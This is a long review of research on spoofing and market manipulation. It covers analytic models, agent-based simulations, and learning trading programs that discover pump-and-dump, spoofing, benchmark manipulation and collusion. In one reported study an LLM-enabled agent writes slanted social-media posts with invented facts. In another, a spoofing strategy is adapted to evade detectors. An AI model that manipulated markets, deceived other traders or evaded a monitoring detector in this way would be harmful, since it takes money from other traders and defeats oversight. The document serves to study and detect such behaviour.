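In the model, an asset is worth either 1 or −1, measured relative to its average value. A market maker sets prices to break even on average. A share $a$ of the other traders know the asset's value, and the rest trade for unrelated reasons. Most traders come to the market once, and each of their orders has a probability $c$ of falling through for an innocent reason. A few traders can come twice in a row without the market maker recognizing them.

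Suppose one of these returning traders wants to buy. Buying directly costs $a$, because that is the chance that a buyer knows the asset is worth 1. The trader can instead place a sell order, cancel it, and then buy. If the market maker knew that the cancelled order and the purchase came from two different honest traders, the two signals would offset each other and the price would be 0. If it knew that it faced a spoofer, it would ignore the cancelled order and charge $a$. Since it can't tell which is the case, it charges a price between 0 and $a$, and the spoofer gets a discount. The discount exists even if the market maker knows exactly how common spoofing is.

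The discount shrinks as spoofing spreads. If a share $m$ of traders spoof and a share $M$ are able to, it equals

$$G(m) = a\left(1 - \frac{m}{m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,(1-M)(1-a^2)}\right)$$

With $a = 0.5$, $c = 0.6$ and $M = 0.2$, each spoofer saves 0.45 if 2 percent of traders spoof, but only 0.30 if 12 percent do. If the expected penalty is 0.30, spoofing therefore settles at 12 percent of traders. Raising the penalty to 0.40 cuts that share to 4.5 percent, and at 0.50 nobody spoofs. Spoofing also depends on honest traders cancelling some of their orders. If honest traders never cancelled ($c = 0$), every cancelled order would come from a spoofer, and the discount would vanish.

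In *Spoofing and price manipulation in order-driven markets*, Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) reach a similar conclusion about a single investor selling a position. The investor's best strategy relies less on false bids as the expected fine rises, and uses none if the fine is large enough.

Because the market maker breaks even, other traders pay for the spoofers' discount. In one of Williams and Skrzypacz's examples, the asset's true value is 1. Spoofing barely changes traders' average buying price, from 0.77 to 0.75, but lowers their average selling price from −0.31 to −0.44. It also makes prices less accurate and more volatile. The model favors spoofers by assuming they can always cancel their false orders before they fill.

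### What happened in simulated markets

The market maker in that model has to read every order. Real traders can choose how closely to follow the order book, and some ignore it. Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated a market in which traders make this choice, and Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) extended the work in a longer paper with the same title.

Their market has one asset, whose value fluctuates around 100,000 over 10,000 time steps. There are either 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Each arrives about once every 200 steps, receives a noisy estimate of the value, and posts an order to buy or sell one unit. The traders also differ in how much they want to hold the asset, so a trade can benefit both sides.

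Some traders, known as "zero intelligence" traders, ignore the order book when setting their own price. They start from their own valuation and demand a random profit margin, but they will accept the best price on offer if it gives them enough of that margin.

Others read the book, using a method called heuristic belief learning. A reader who wants to buy estimates the chance that a bid at price $P$ will trade as

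$$f(P) = \frac{T + A}{T + A + R}$$

where $T$ counts recent bids at or below $P$ that traded, $A$ counts asks at or below $P$, and $R$ counts bids at or above $P$ that failed. The reader then picks the price that maximizes the profit from a trade times the chance of getting it.

Here is a made-up example of how a spoof distorts this estimate. A buyer who values the asset at 110 is choosing between bids of 99 and 101. In the buyer's records, 8 of 10 bids at 99 traded, as did 9 of 10 at 101. The expected profits are 11 × 0.8 = 8.8 and 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, so the buyer bids 99. A spoofer then displays bids for 200 units at 99. As these go unfilled, they begin to count as failed bids. Once they count as ten failures, the estimated chance of trading at 99 falls to 8/20, or 40 percent, and the expected profit falls to 11 × 0.4 = 4.4. The expected profit from bidding 101 is still 8.1, so the buyer bids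 101.

The simulated spoofer does much the same thing. From step 1,000 onward, it keeps bids for 200 units one tick below the best bid, in markets where the average depth on each side is only 12 or 30 units. It reacts instantly whenever the best bid changes, so its false orders never trade.

To find out which strategies would last, Wang and Wellman searched for approximate equilibria, mixes of strategies in which no trader could gain by switching. Traders could choose among seven strategies that ignored the order book and four that used it. The search started with everyone using the same strategy, checked whether a single trader would earn more with another, and added strategies until no profitable switch remained. They ran 20,000 simulations of each combination of strategies to average out luck. Testing every combination for 28 traders would have taken too long, so they approximated the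 market with a four-player game, in which one player stood for a single trader and the other three for nine traders each.

They did this for 18 markets, which differed in the number of traders, the size of the shocks to the asset's value, and the noise in traders' own information. Without a spoofer, 16 of the markets had an equilibrium with at least some readers, compared with 14 when a spoofer was present. The table shows six of the markets. Surplus is the ordinary traders' total gain from trading, and "or" separates different equilibria of the same market.

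| Traders | Value shocks | Noise | Readers without spoofer | Readers with spoofer | Surplus without spoofer | Surplus with spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Low | Medium | 100% | 91% | 18,189 | 18,040 |
| 28 | Medium | Low | 58% or 0% | 0% | 17,947 or 16,693 | 16,774 |
| 28 | High | High | 87% | 97% | 18,253 | 17,999 |
| 65 | Low | High | 94% | 80% or 74% | 42,946 | 43,061 or 43,103 |
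| 65 | Medium | Medium | 56% | 52% | 42,807 or 42,745 | 42,624 |
| 65 | High | Medium | 37% or 32% | 0% | 42,383 or 42,144 | 40,091 |

Reading the order book usually became less common, but it remained worthwhile in most markets because most of the information in the book was still good. Where readers stayed, surplus fell only slightly, and in the large market with low shocks and noisy information it did not fall. The largest drop in surplus that spoofing clearly caused was about 5 percent, in the last row of the table, where readers disappeared. Most of that drop probably came from losing the readers, who make prices more accurate and help everyone trade.

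The researchers also added the spoofer while holding everyone's strategy fixed, so any change had to come from readers reacting to the false bids. Prices rose in every market that had readers. The effect tended to grow over time where readers outnumbered the traders who ignored the book, because the readers' higher bids reinforced each other's mistaken estimates. It tended to fade where readers were outnumbered. In the 28-trader markets, readers lost 184 on average and the other traders gained 19. In the 65-trader markets, readers lost 238 and the others gained 40.

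In one test, the spoofer bought a unit at a low price, waited 1,000 steps and sold it at a high price, with or without displaying false bids while it waited. Spoofing raised its average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in the small markets and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the large ones. These gains are reliable but tiny, and the spoofer faced no fines and no risk of its false bids being filled by accident.

A later experiment was more favorable to spoofing. Wang and colleagues let the manipulator build up a larger position and choose whether to spoof. With an ordinary order book, it chose to spoof every time in all four equilibria they found. Judging from the surplus figures, being able to spoof raised its profit from about 400 to around 520 in a market with low shocks and noisy information, and from about 240 to more than 400 in a market with medium shocks and medium noise.

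So spoofing can be profitable even in a market where its victims do better by reading the order book than by ignoring it. The main weakness of the evidence, which both papers acknowledge, is that traders could choose only from a short list of strategies, and a better one outside the list might overturn any of these equilibria. The researchers also wrote the spoofing strategy, so the simulations don't test whether a program would discover it. Each market had only one spoofer, so spoofing could not spread to other traders.

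### An illustration with two populations

A simple example shows what might happen if it could. The payoffs are invented. Let $r$ be the share of traders who read the book and $f$ the share of large orders that are fake. A fake order earns $10r$, because it works only on readers, and costs 4 in fees, risk and expected fines. Reading the book gains 3 when a large order is honest and loses 9 when it is fake. Ignoring the book and posting only honest orders both earn zero. The net payoffs are

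$$\text{spoofing: } 10r - 4 \qquad\qquad \text{reading: } 3(1-f) - 9f = 3 - 12f$$

Spoofing, which means placing fake orders to mislead other traders, pays if more than 40 percent of traders read the order book. Reading the order book pays if less than 25 percent of large orders are fake.

Suppose that spoofers, who place fake orders, and readers, who trade on what they see in the order book, are both rare at first. Reading pays, so readers multiply. Once their share passes 40 percent, spoofing pays too, and fake orders spread. When more than a quarter of large orders are fake, readers start to lose money and their numbers fall. When too few readers are left for spoofing to pay, fake orders become rare and reading pays again. This cycle doesn't require planning, because firms can drive it just by retiring programs that lose money.

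If each strategy grows at a rate proportional to its advantage, the shares change according to

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = r(1-r)(3-12f), \qquad \frac{df}{dt} = f(1-f)(10r-4)$$

and they circle the point $r = 0.4$, $f = 0.25$ forever without reaching it. Starting with 40 percent readers and 10 percent fakes, the share of readers swings between about 20 and 63 percent, and the share of fakes between 10 and 46 percent. Averaged over a full cycle, the shares are exactly 40 and 25 percent. The reason is that $f$ ends each cycle where it began, so spoofing's average net payoff over the cycle must be zero, and that requires an average $r$ of 0.4. The same argument applies to reading.

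If the authorities double the cost of spoofing to 8, spoofing pays only when more than 80 percent of traders read the book. Reading still pays whenever fewer than 25 percent of orders are fake, so the center of the cycle moves to $r = 0.8$, but the share of fake orders there stays at $f = 0.25$.

The penalty works at first, as spoofers lose money and fake orders become rarer. But this makes the order book more trustworthy, so more traders become readers, until there are enough of them to make spoofing profitable again. A regulator who checked the results early would probably conclude that the penalty had worked. In the long run, the chance that a randomly chosen trader is a reader facing a fake order doubles, from 0.4 × 0.25 = 10 percent to 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 percent.

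Only a cost above 10 ends spoofing, because then it loses money even if everyone reads the book.

### Which assumptions drive this result

The fake share stays at 25 percent because all readers are identical and stop reading at the same point. If the gain from reading honest orders instead varies evenly across traders from 0 to 6, with the same average of 3, those who benefit least from the book stop reading first. The balance point is then about 29 percent fakes at a cost of 4 and about 12 percent at a cost of 8. Real traders certainly differ in how much they need the book, so the claim that penalties have no effect on the share of fakes is too strong. But a penalty still loses part of its effect because it makes the book more trustworthy.

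For penalties to leave the share of fakes unchanged, readers must also be free to stop reading orders. Williams and Skrzypacz found that higher penalties reduce spoofing, but their model differs from the example mainly in that the market maker can react less to orders but cannot stop reading them. Higher penalties also reduce spoofing in the example if everyone always reads but reacts less as fakes spread, so that spoofing earns $10(1-f)$. The fake share then settles at 60 percent with a cost of 4 and at 20 percent with a cost of 8. If readers can both react less and stop reading, so that spoofing earns $10r(1-f)$, the fake share returns to 25 percent for any cost up to 7.5. Penalties therefore cut the share of fakes most reliably in markets where the main victims have to keep reading orders, as market makers generally do.

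How fast traders adapt doesn't affect the averages. If readers adapt ten times faster than spoofers, the swings look different, but the averages are still 40 and 25 percent.

Traders in the example also have only two options, trusting the book completely or ignoring it. A third option could be careful reading, which gains 2 from honest orders and loses nothing to fakes. It beats trusting the book completely once fakes exceed 10 percent, so the fake share now settles there. Doubling the cost of spoofing again leaves that share unchanged and only raises the proportion of readers who trust the book completely from 40 to 80 percent. If careful reading gained just as much from honest orders, nobody would have a reason to trust the book completely, and spoofers would have no one to deceive.

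Wang and colleagues found something close to this in their simulations. They let traders who read the order book ignore orders at one price level, such as the second-best, where the spoofer normally placed its false bids. These traders lost little by ignoring that level when there was no spoofer. In the market with low shocks and noisy information, one equilibrium without a spoofer had a surplus of about 42,100. Adding the spoofer reduced the surplus to about 41,700, but it returned to about 42,100 in another equilibrium where everyone ignored the second level.

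The defense depends on knowing where the false orders will be. When the researchers moved them deeper into the order book, the spoof affected ordinary readers less and earned less. But readers who ignore only the second level have no protection against false orders at the third, so a spoofer that adapted, as its victims do, would have a reason to place them there.

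## Can a program told only to make money discover manipulation?

Wang and colleagues wrote the spoofers in their simulations by hand, but a program told only to make money has to discover manipulation for itself. Since 2020, several researchers have built such programs, and most of these programs found some form of manipulation. But a learning program can only combine the actions researchers give it, against the traders they include, so the results depend heavily on those choices.

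### A schedule of 800 trades

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) simulates a market for one stock with 900 ordinary traders and one learning program. The ordinary traders take turns placing orders for a single share. Each bases its price on the recent price trend, random noise, and how far the market price is from the stock's fundamental value of 10,000. The program gets 800 turns, and on each it can buy one share at the best ask, sell one at the best bid, or do nothing. It cannot leave orders waiting in the book, so it cannot spoof.

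A genetic algorithm chose the program's trades. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions, random at first. The algorithm ran the market once for each of 10,000 lists, kept the 400 that earned the most, and changed the others through crossover and mutation. It did this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million market runs. Those runs covered only a tiny fraction of the possible lists, whose number has 382 digits.

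Under the winning list, the program bought heavily at the start, which drove up the price. The price kept rising after the program had mostly stopped buying, because the other traders were following the trend. The program sold its shares to them at higher prices. This is a pump-and-dump without the misleading news, and Mizuta considers it plain market manipulation.

Mizuta also ran the program in a market where its orders had no effect on prices. There it mostly bought shares that were cheap relative to their fundamental value, and the pump-and-sell pattern disappeared, so the pattern depended on the program's ability to move the price. But this comparison also removed other traders' reactions to its orders. A better test for functional deception would let the program's orders move the price while preventing other traders from following trends.

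The ordinary traders were unusually easy to fool. Mizuta drew each trader's weight on fundamental value at random from between 0 and 1, and its weight on the trend from between 0 and 100. Suppose a trader with average weights sees the price rise by 1 percent, from 10,000 to 10,100. Leaving out noise, the trader expects a further return of about

$$\frac{0.5 \times (-1\%) + 50 \times 1\%}{0.5 + 50 + 0.5} \approx 0.97\%$$

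The trader therefore expects the price to rise by nearly another 1 percent. The stock is now overpriced, but that lowers the forecast by only a hundredth of a percentage point. With these weights, only four or five of the 900 traders would typically base their forecasts more on value than on the trend. Real markets have trend followers too, but they also have investors who sell when a stock gets too expensive.

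Every simulation used the same random numbers, so the algorithm was fitting 800 trades to one simulated day. The winning list is therefore not really a trading strategy, since it would be useless on another day. Mizuta ran the whole procedure only once, arguing that one success is enough to show that unplanned manipulation is possible. That is correct, but one run can't show how often a learning program would discover manipulation.

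### Why historical prices hide manipulation

Firms usually test a trading program with a backtest, which runs it on recorded prices that cannot respond to its orders. Suppose a stock stayed at 100 dollars all day. In a backtest, a program that buys 1,000 shares and sells them an hour later earns nothing. In the real market, the purchase might have pushed the price to 101 dollars and attracted trend followers who took it to 103. Because the recorded price stays at 100, even a very capable program can't learn from this data that pumping the price would have been profitable.

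Mizuta concludes that nobody needs to worry about a program discovering manipulation as long as it learns only from backtests. But firms have a good reason to go beyond backtests, which also leave out the cost of moving the price and so make large trades look more profitable than they are. A firm can fix this by training its program in a simulation where other traders react, or by letting it keep learning while it trades live. With either method, the program can also learn that manipulation is profitable.

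Some simulators replay historical orders, not just prices, through a simulated exchange. The program's orders trade against the recorded ones, so it can move the price for a while, but the recorded orders stay the same whatever it does. A program could probably learn to push up a closing price in such a simulator, but it couldn't learn to spoof, because no one would react to a false bid.

### A program that learned to spoof

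Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, gave a program the tools that Mizuta's lacked. The simulated market has 500 zero-intelligence traders, who ignore the order book, and 500 value traders, who compare the price with their own estimate of the stock's value. It also has 10 high-frequency traders, who predict short-term price changes from the balance of bids and asks. A spoofer can fool only these ten. Their messages take 21 to 399 microseconds to reach the exchange, while the learning program's take 33 nanoseconds, making it more than 600 times as fast as the fastest of them.

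Byrd first put a hand-written spoofer in this market and used its records to train a neural network to recognize spoofing. The network takes a trader's last 20 order messages and produces a score between 0 and 1. It uses only whether each message placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell, not the price or size. This was enough to identify the hand-written spoofer almost perfectly, with one missed case and 36 false alarms in more than 500,000 test sequences.

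The learning programs used Q-learning. Their reward was the gain or loss in dollars each time they closed a position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. Each program received up to seven yes-or-no facts about its situation, such as whether it held shares and whether it had unfilled orders. It had six possible actions, so its whole strategy fit in a table of at most 2⁷ × 6 = 768 numbers.

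A restricted version could only buy at the market price, sell, or wait. After ten simulated days of training, it earned an average of $405 a day over 100 test days and had a spoofing score of practically zero. An unrestricted version could also place bids slightly below the market price, cancel them, and refresh them when the price moved. Byrd chose the size of these bids.

| Size of waiting bids | Program's average daily profit | Average daily loss of the nine slower book readers |
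|---|---|---|
| 750 | $23,644 | $118,565 |
| 1,000 | $100,450 | $293,520 |
| 1,500 | $120,997 | $546,697 |
| 2,500 | $61,764 | $756,587 |

The unrestricted program's average spoofing score was 0.755 across all sizes tested. Byrd's hand-written spoofing policy with the same actions scored 0.842. Nobody had told the program to spoof, and it often earned more than the hand-written spoofers.

Bids for more than 1,500 shares harmed others more but earned the program less. The unrestricted program occasionally had catastrophic losses, which Byrd suspects happened when its false bids traded by accident.

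The program also kept very little of what its victims lost. When it placed bids for 2,500 shares, the ten traders who read the order book together lost about 7 million dollars a day, calculated from Byrd's averages. The program's profit of 61,764 dollars was less than 1 percent of that, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the book. Anyone who judges the damage by a spoofer's profit can therefore greatly underestimate it.

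### How much of the answer was built in

Byrd's program had to discover when to use its actions, but the actions suited spoofing very well. The refresh action cancels the program's bids and places them again near the new price, which is what a spoofer must do to keep false bids close to the market without letting them trade. One of the seven facts is whether the market has moved since the program placed its waiting order. Before training the program, Byrd checked that someone could write a profitable spoofing policy with these facts and actions.

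The result is still informative, because honest market makers also place, refresh and cancel bids all day, so a designer who never thought about spoofing could easily supply the same actions. Each action is legal by itself, so a compliance officer who reviewed them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

The gap between 405 dollars and 61,764 dollars doesn't show what cancelling alone is worth, because the restricted program could neither cancel orders nor place waiting bids.

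The bigger problem is that the victims keep the same strategy despite heavy losses. Even when the only learning program was the restricted one, the nine slower book readers each lost nearly 1,800 dollars a day on average, while the fastest earned about 2,100. In a competitive market, most of the nine would probably have closed or changed their strategy before any spoofer arrived. In the simulation, they keep following the order book even while it costs each of them hundreds of thousands of dollars a day.

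In Wang and Wellman's simulations, traders could choose to ignore the order book, and in the test with a single unit, spoofing raised the spoofer's profit by only 2 to 9 percent. Byrd's unrestricted program earned about 150 times as much as the restricted one. The two markets differ in many ways, but the gain was probably larger in Byrd's market in large part because the victims there never learn.

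### Teaching the program not to spoof

Byrd then used the recognizer to discourage spoofing, in two ways. One version of the program received less reward when it closed a profitable position after a suspicious sequence of orders. If $r$ is the profit and $\Theta$ is the spoofing score, the program's reward was

$$r' = r \times (1 - \Theta)$$

The other version kept its full reward, but before each decision the recognizer scored the program's recent history as it would look after each possible action. The program then became less likely to choose actions that made its history look suspicious.

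| Program | Average daily profit | Spoofing score |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | $405 | 0.000 |
| Unrestricted, bids for 2,500 shares | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Guided through its reward | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Guided through its choice of actions | $21,871 | 0.043 |

The catastrophic losses disappeared too. Byrd concludes that the guided programs made good profits without learning to spoof.

The guided programs earned about 40 times as much as an honest policy that Byrd wrote by hand. The nine slower book readers each lost about $85,000 a day to them, far less than they lost to the unrestricted program but nearly 50 times what they lost to the restricted one. The most likely explanation is that the guided programs were still misleading the readers, either occasionally or in ways that the recognizer did not flag. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can inhibit only behavior that the recognizer detects.

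The reward formula also works only if the recognizer is extremely confident. Suppose a spoof earns 150 times as much as an honest trade. If the recognizer gives the spoof a score of 0.9, the program still receives a tenth of the profit, as much as it would earn from 15 honest trades. The honest trade earns a larger reward only when the spoof's score exceeds 1 − 1/150, or about 0.993.

Any program that trains against a detector has an incentive to find what the detector misses. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which Wang and Wellman adapted a spoofing strategy to evade better and better detectors. The adapted strategy evaded them but was less effective at spoofing.

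### Manipulation without gullible traders

Some kinds of manipulation don't require anyone to read the order book. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2022) simulates a market whose trades determine a benchmark. One trader holds outside contracts that pay out according to the benchmark. The others have no stake in it and use zero-intelligence strategies. The contract holder is trained with deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network where Byrd used a table.

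A made-up example shows how pushing the benchmark can make money. Suppose a stock is worth 100 dollars, each share a trader buys raises the closing price by a tenth of a cent, and the trader's contract pays 1,000 dollars for every dollar the closing price rises. Buying 1,000 shares raises the price by a dollar. The trader overpays by about 50 cents a share on average, or 500 dollars in total, but collects 1,000 dollars on the contract.

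More generally, let the contract pay $H$ dollars per dollar of price increase, and let each share bought raise the price by $\lambda$ dollars. The net gain from buying $n$ shares is

$$\lambda H n - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda n^2$$

This gain is largest at $n = H$, where it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda H^2$. Without fees or fines, some manipulation is therefore profitable for even the smallest contract, and doubling the contract's size quadruples the maximum gain.

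In the simulation, the manipulator again earned less from trading itself but more than made up the difference through the benchmark. Manipulation reduced the traders' combined gains within the market, and Shearer and Rauterberg conclude that it also hurts outsiders who hold the opposite side of the manipulator's contracts.

Traders can protect themselves against spoofing by ignoring the order book, but that wouldn't help here, because the manipulator really does buy the shares. So the main objection to Byrd's experiment, that the victims never learn, is much weaker here. The manipulator's incentive comes from contracts that the researchers gave it. A real firm could easily create the same incentive without meaning to, by training a program to maximize the firm's total profit when that includes contracts tied to the benchmark.

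Researchers can also build manipulation into the reward more directly. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), the simulated traders learn their own behavior, but the researchers represent manipulation by rewarding traders for following momentum and trading a lot. If such traders behave like manipulators, that isn't evidence that they would have learned to manipulate if rewarded only for profit.

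### When spoofing is a market maker's best strategy

Experiments with one program at a time can't show how common the problem is. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) works out when a market maker's most profitable strategy involves spoofing. Under those conditions, any algorithm that finds that strategy will spoof, whatever its learning method.

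Their market maker's inputs are the number of shares it holds and the state of the order book. The book is "buy-heavy" if the best bid has more than twice as many shares as the best ask, "sell-heavy" in the opposite case, and otherwise neutral. At each step, the market maker can place an ordinary limit order for one share, place a large limit order that it will cancel before the next step, trade immediately at the market price, or do nothing. Its reward is the change in its wealth minus a penalty $\alpha q^2$, where $q$ is the number of shares it holds and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

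The best strategy includes spoofing for at least some values of $\alpha$ if orders' chances of trading meet two conditions. First, an offer to sell must be most likely to trade when the book is buy-heavy and least likely when it is sell-heavy, and the reverse must hold for bids. Second, offers must trade more often than bids in a buy-heavy book, and less often in a sell-heavy one.

The figures for Cisco's stock show how this works. They give the chance that an order at the best price trades within five seconds.

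| Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | 6.7% | 10.1% | 17.7% |
| Bid to buy | 18.5% | 10.3% | 7.1% |

Suppose the market maker wants to sell a share in a sell-heavy book and has two five-second steps to do it. If it offers the share in both steps and the book stays sell-heavy, its chance of selling is 1 − (1 − 0.067)², or 13 percent. If it first displays a large bid that makes the book buy-heavy and then offers the share, the chance is 17.7 percent. In a neutral book, two honest offers would succeed 19 percent of the time, so displaying the bid first would not help it sell faster.

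The false bid also has an 18.5 percent chance of trading. The market maker may benefit if it does, because it can then resell the extra share in a book that is now buy-heavy and earn the spread. A market maker with a low aversion to holding shares is therefore more likely to manipulate. Manipulation becomes less attractive as the spread narrows, and it stops being profitable as the spread approaches zero.

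Cartea and colleagues checked the conditions with Nasdaq data from April 2023 for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla, using time steps of half a second, one second and five seconds. The required relationships between bids and offers held for every stock and step length. They concluded that Nasdaq's market conditions are conducive to algorithms learning to spoof.

This is evidence about incentives, and no algorithm was trained in the live market. The data also support the conclusion less strongly than they appear to. When a real order book is buy-heavy, the cause is often real buyers or good news, which is partly why offers trade so quickly. A false bid creates the same imbalance without the buyers, so the 17.7 percent in the table probably overstates what a spoofer could achieve.

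The researchers relaxed their assumption that a large order always tilts the book. For most of the stocks, spoofing could still be optimal if the large order failed up to a limit of between 20 and 50 percent of the time, depending on the stock. For Cisco and Intel, the limit was between 4 and 20 percent. In the relaxed model, though, a book tilted by a false order still attracts as many traders as one tilted by real demand.

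Their model also assumes that at most one share of a large order can trade. This removes the spoofer's biggest risk, which is having to buy all the shares in an order it meant to cancel.

Cartea and colleagues correctly emphasize that they did not give the market maker any single action that spoofs the book, but the large order comes close. It has the same price and chance of trading as the small order, and at most one share of either can trade. The only difference is that the large order changes what other traders see. If they stopped reacting to the book, the market maker would have no reason to prefer the large order, so placing it is functional deception by the test in the first section.

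García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, narrows the definition of spoofing in this model. He calls the whole pattern quote-based manipulation and reserves "spoofing" for cases where the market maker would rather not have the large order trade. In the original study's Amazon example, manipulation was optimal only when the market maker wanted its large order to trade, so it isn't spoofing under the new definition. In the Cisco example, both spoofing and other quote-based manipulation occurred. García Arenas also added price trends, several price levels and large orders that could trade more than one share, and found that manipulation could still arise in every case.

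### When noise hides the opportunity

A program may not find manipulation even if it is the best strategy. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* tests this in a market where prices do not move in proportion to order size.

A trader can exploit a market without false orders if one large order moves the price less than many small orders of the same total size. Suppose an order for $n$ shares permanently moves the price by $\sqrt{n}$ cents. A trader who buys 100 shares one at a time raises the price by 100 cents and pays an average of about 50 cents per share above the starting price. Selling all 100 shares in one order lowers the price by only 10 cents, to 90 cents above where it started. The trader makes about 40 cents per share, or 40 dollars. If the price response were proportional to order size, the sale would push the price back to where it started and the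 profit would disappear.

The study compares two ways of finding profitable manipulation from the same amount of simulated data. The first method is given the correct form of the price response, estimates its parameters, and then calculates the best trades. The second is a neural network that learns by trial and error and is given no model of how prices respond. At intermediate volatility, the neural network found profitable manipulation and did better than the first method, whose estimates suffered from sampling error. At low volatility, the first method did better. At high volatility, neither method found any profitable manipulation.

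The detection-time formula from earlier helps explain the failure at high volatility. If a round of manipulation earns 40 dollars on average and random price changes add a standard deviation of 100 dollars, it takes about 25 rounds for the profit to stand out at two standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1,000 dollars, it takes about 2,500 rounds. High volatility can therefore keep a program from learning to manipulate the market, because random price changes obscure the profit.

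The result at low volatility implies that a firm can end up with a manipulative strategy even if it never uses a learning agent and only estimates how prices respond before calculating its best trades.

### A trader that slants its posts

In all these experiments, the program could influence others only by trading or placing orders. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) let a learning trader post on social media as well as trade.

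About every 30 seconds, the trader chooses how many shares to buy or sell and picks a sentiment value between −1 and 1. The software translates that value into words such as "extremely negative" and passes them, along with recent orders, to a small language model, which writes a post about the stock. The trader's reward is the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. It has no information about what the sentiment value does.

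The only other active trader reads a sample of posts about once a minute, labels them as positive, neutral or negative with a second language model, and trades in the direction of the prevailing mood. The rest of the market is replayed Nasdaq orders. Byrd tested eight stocks and one fund on five days, running 180 trials in which the learning trader could post and 180 in which it could not.

The ability to post raised the learning trader's average profit by about 50 percent, from roughly 530 to 800 dollars per trial, and its profit rose for seven of the nine securities. The trader that read the posts lost 14 percent more. Byrd concludes that the learning trader had learned to slant its posts so that the reader would trade in a direction that helped the learning trader.

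Some of the posts contained invented facts. One accused other traders of a pump-and-dump and falsely claimed that 10,000 shares of Apple had been sold within minutes. Yet no part of the system seems to intend to deceive. One part picks a number because it has been profitable, and another writes the kind of post it is asked for.

The evidence that the posts caused the extra profit is fairly weak. The 14 percent is only about $2.50 per trial, while the learning trader gained $270. Most of its extra profit must have come from the replayed orders, perhaps because the reader's trades moved prices in a helpful direction. Profits also varied a lot between trials. If the trials were independent, the $270 would be only about 1.4 standard errors above zero. Using the same days in both experiments makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than that, but a version with randomly slanted posts would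 have been a better check.

The reader also follows a fixed rule, so it never learns to distrust the posts. Byrd suggests replacing the reader with a trader that learns, which could show how much manipulation it takes before traders begin to ignore social media.

### From one program to many

A program can find a manipulative strategy that is useless to anyone else. Mizuta's list of 800 trades works on only one simulated day. Byrd measured the effect of the slanted posts using the same hour of data that the trader had learned from. When a similar trader worked alone and without posts, its average profit fell from more than 500 dollars in the hour it had trained on to about 20 dollars in a half hour later that day. If slanted posts lose their value just as quickly, rivals will gain little by copying them.

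The spoofing program from 2022 is more likely to spread, because it kept making money on simulated days not used in its training. Its strategy is a table of a few hundred numbers, which an employee could take to another firm on a phone.

It is unclear what would happen if manipulators and their victims could both adapt, because none of these experiments tested that. Wang and Wellman studied victims that adapted to a spoofer whose strategy was written by hand. Byrd let a spoofer learn against victims that could not. Cartea and colleagues put two manipulating market makers in one order book, but all the other traders responded to the book in a fixed way.

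If the book readers in Byrd's market could quit, many presumably would after a few days of such losses. The spoofing program's income would then fall toward the few hundred dollars a day that honest trading earned. Since every message to the exchange costs money, a program that kept learning would gradually stop placing bids that no one reacted to. Spoofing could return, as in the cycle in the previous section, if enough readers came back and some firm had kept a copy of the table.

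## Do learning traders come to collude or move prices together?

Most of the programs in the previous section learned alone, against traders whose rules never changed. When several learning programs share a market, each adapts to the others, and they may settle into a pattern that none of them would have found alone. Economists first studied this among programs that set prices for ordinary goods.

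"Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (Emilio Calvano and co-authors, 2020) simulated competing sellers that set prices by Q-learning. Each program could react to the previous period's prices and learned only from its own profit. The programs typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both drifted back to high prices over the next several periods. The price war usually made the initial cut unprofitable.

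In a 2020 working paper, Stephanie Assad and co-authors looked for a similar effect among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They estimate that adopting the software raised margins by about 9 percent, but only for stations with competitors nearby. Where only two stations competed, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted it and did not change if only one did. The increase took about a year to appear, which fits a slow learning process. But they had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in pricing, and they did not know how it worked. A program that did no learning but matched every price cut within minutes would also discourage rivals from cutting prices.

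### Two traders who know too much

Financial markets should make collusion harder, because random orders from other people hide what a rival is doing. Dou and colleagues built a simulated market to test how much this matters. In each period, a new asset trades and then pays out its value. Two Q-learning programs know that value in advance, while noise traders place random orders. Contrarian investors, whom the paper calls information-insensitive, ignore news and buy when the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sees the combined orders of the programs and the noise traders, and sets a price that balances the cost of holding the asset against pricing errors.

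If each program trades the amount that earns it the most in the current period, given what the other does, the price moves on average two-thirds of the way from the asset's long-run average to its true value. A cartel would move it only halfway. The proportions are the same in the first section's toy example, where the two traders earned 16 dollars each when they competed and closed 8 dollars of a 12-dollar gap, and 18 dollars each when they held back and closed 6.

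Dou and colleagues measure collusion by the share of the cartel's extra profit that the programs capture:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\pi$ is a program's actual profit, $\pi^N$ is the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ is the cartel profit. With little noise and many contrarian investors, $\Delta$ averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs, and profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level. In the toy example, a $\Delta$ of 0.75 would mean earning 17.50 dollars each. The traders could do this by buying 3.5 units each, which would give them three-quarters of the cartel's extra profit for half of its cut in purchases.

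The programs earned almost the same average profit when there was much more noise, but the money came from different people. The table shows average gains and losses per period in a market with many contrarian investors. The market maker roughly broke even in every case.

| Size of random orders (standard deviation) | Each program | Contrarian investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
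| 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

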